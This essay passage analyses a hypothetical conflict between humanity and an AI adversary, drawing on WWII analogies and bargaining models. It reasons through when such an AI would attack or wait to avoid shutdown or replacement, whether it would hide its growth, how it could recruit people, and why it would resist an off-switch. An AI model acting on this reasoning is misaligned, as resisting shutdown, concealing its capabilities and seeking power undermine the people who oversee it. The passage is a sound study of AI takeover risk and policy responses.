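Other AI systems might be the most useful allies against an AI adversary. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if AI systems everywhere joined forces against people. That follows if the systems coordinate, as he assumes, but he offers little evidence that they would. Systems from different companies might have conflicting aims, and some might remain under human control. People would still have to work out which ones to trust, probably in a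 hurry.

An AI adversary would also want outside help, especially from people. Germany had trouble exploiting conquered territory where people had nothing to gain from its victory, but an AI that needed engineers could offer them good pay and safety for their families. In Mark Harrison's account of the Soviet crisis, whether people stayed loyal depended partly on who they expected to win, so an AI that looked likely to win would find recruiting easier.

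For the same reason, an AI that still needed human labour might offer tolerable terms, as Germany did to France in 1940. People might keep the power stations running in return for peace, even if that gave the AI time to build robots to replace them. Lee hopes that people would refuse to live under an AI's orders, but France's acceptance of Germany's terms is a reason to doubt that they would.

Refusing would also harm the people who refused, because a mass shutdown would cut off supplies they need. Stored copies of an AI could wait months without electricity and lose only time, while a city could not last a week without its pumps. The AI's dependence on human industry gives people real bargaining power only if they have prepared to live without that industry for longer than the AI's remaining machines can keep working. The will to continue would therefore depend heavily on readiness.

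### Whether an AI would wait

Germany and Japan attacked partly because they expected their enemies to pull further ahead. An AI adversary would have reason to wait if it expected to gain better hardware and more control over industry each year. By waiting, it could let people build the factories and supply lines it lacked.

Waiting also carries a risk that people will find it, shut it down or replace it. Suppose an AI has a chance *p*₁ of winning today and *p*₂ of winning later, and a chance *s* of losing its opportunity in between. If it cares only about winning, it does better to wait when

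(1 − *s*) × *p*₂ > *p*₁

To use invented numbers, if an AI had a 10 per cent chance of success today and a 60 per cent chance later, it would wait unless the risk of losing the later opportunity was above 83 per cent. If its chance today was 30 per cent, it would attack at any risk above 50 per cent. An AI that was certain to be replaced by one with different aims would gain nothing by waiting and might attack at very poor odds. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about systems that know developers will soon replace them. Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in 1941, when they thought peace would ruin their country.

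People would face the opposite problem. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* analyses it with a standard model of bargaining between states. War destroys things both sides want, so there is normally a deal that both would prefer to fighting. But a deal can fail if one side is growing stronger and can't credibly promise to keep it.

Suppose people and an AI are dividing resources worth 100 a year. A war would reduce that to 80 a year, and the winner would take all of it. If people have a 70 per cent chance of winning now, fighting is worth an average of 56 a year to them, or 168 over three years. If their chance falls to 10 per cent next year, fighting will then be worth only 8 a year, and they can't count on any deal that gives them more. Even if the AI let them keep everything this year, they could be sure of only 100 + 8 + 8 = 116 over the same three years, so they would have a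 reason to attack first. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide its growth or to attack before they did.

Sudden jumps in AI capabilities would be especially dangerous because they would leave little time to adjust a deal. Goldstein also thinks an off-switch would be hard to bargain over, because an AI that accepted one would give up most of its power to enforce the rest of the agreement.

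People can still threaten to shut down an AI system that has almost no chance of winning, because it can do little in response and leaving it alone would let its chances improve. The threat becomes riskier once the AI has a serious chance. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, measuring those capabilities more carefully and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. A cap would help with the waiting problem most directly, because an AI that didn't expect to grow stronger would have less to gain from delay, and people would have less reason to fear what it could do later. But a cap that took effect when an AI was already strong could make it attack sooner.

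### Whether human wars are a fair comparison

No country has fought an enemy that could copy its best planner a million times or think many times faster than its opponents. In wars between humans, both sides have also had cities and families to protect, and Goldstein argues that such similarities have helped people limit their wars. In Korea, for example, the United States and China kept the fighting away from each other's territory. An AI might have no civilians or recognizable borders, so the two sides could struggle to agree on where to stop even if both wanted to.

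Goldstein applies his model only to AI with roughly human-level power. He accepts that strategic models are little help in understanding an opponent so much stronger that it loses almost nothing by fighting, as when a person steps on an anthill. Yudkowsky and Soares write about that kind of opponent. The cases of 1939–45 can't refute their argument, because both sides in those wars were equally intelligent.

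But the cases can still help with the narrower question of whether physical needs would slow an AI adversary enough to give people time to interfere. Armies had physical needs, such as fuel, weapons and repairs, however clever their commanders were, and data centres likewise need electricity and spare parts. A superintelligence might meet those needs much faster, but it would still have to build, test and deploy something while people controlled most of the world's machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares' confidence depends on this happening too quickly for people to interfere, and chess is no evidence that it would, because a chess program doesn't have to build its own pieces.
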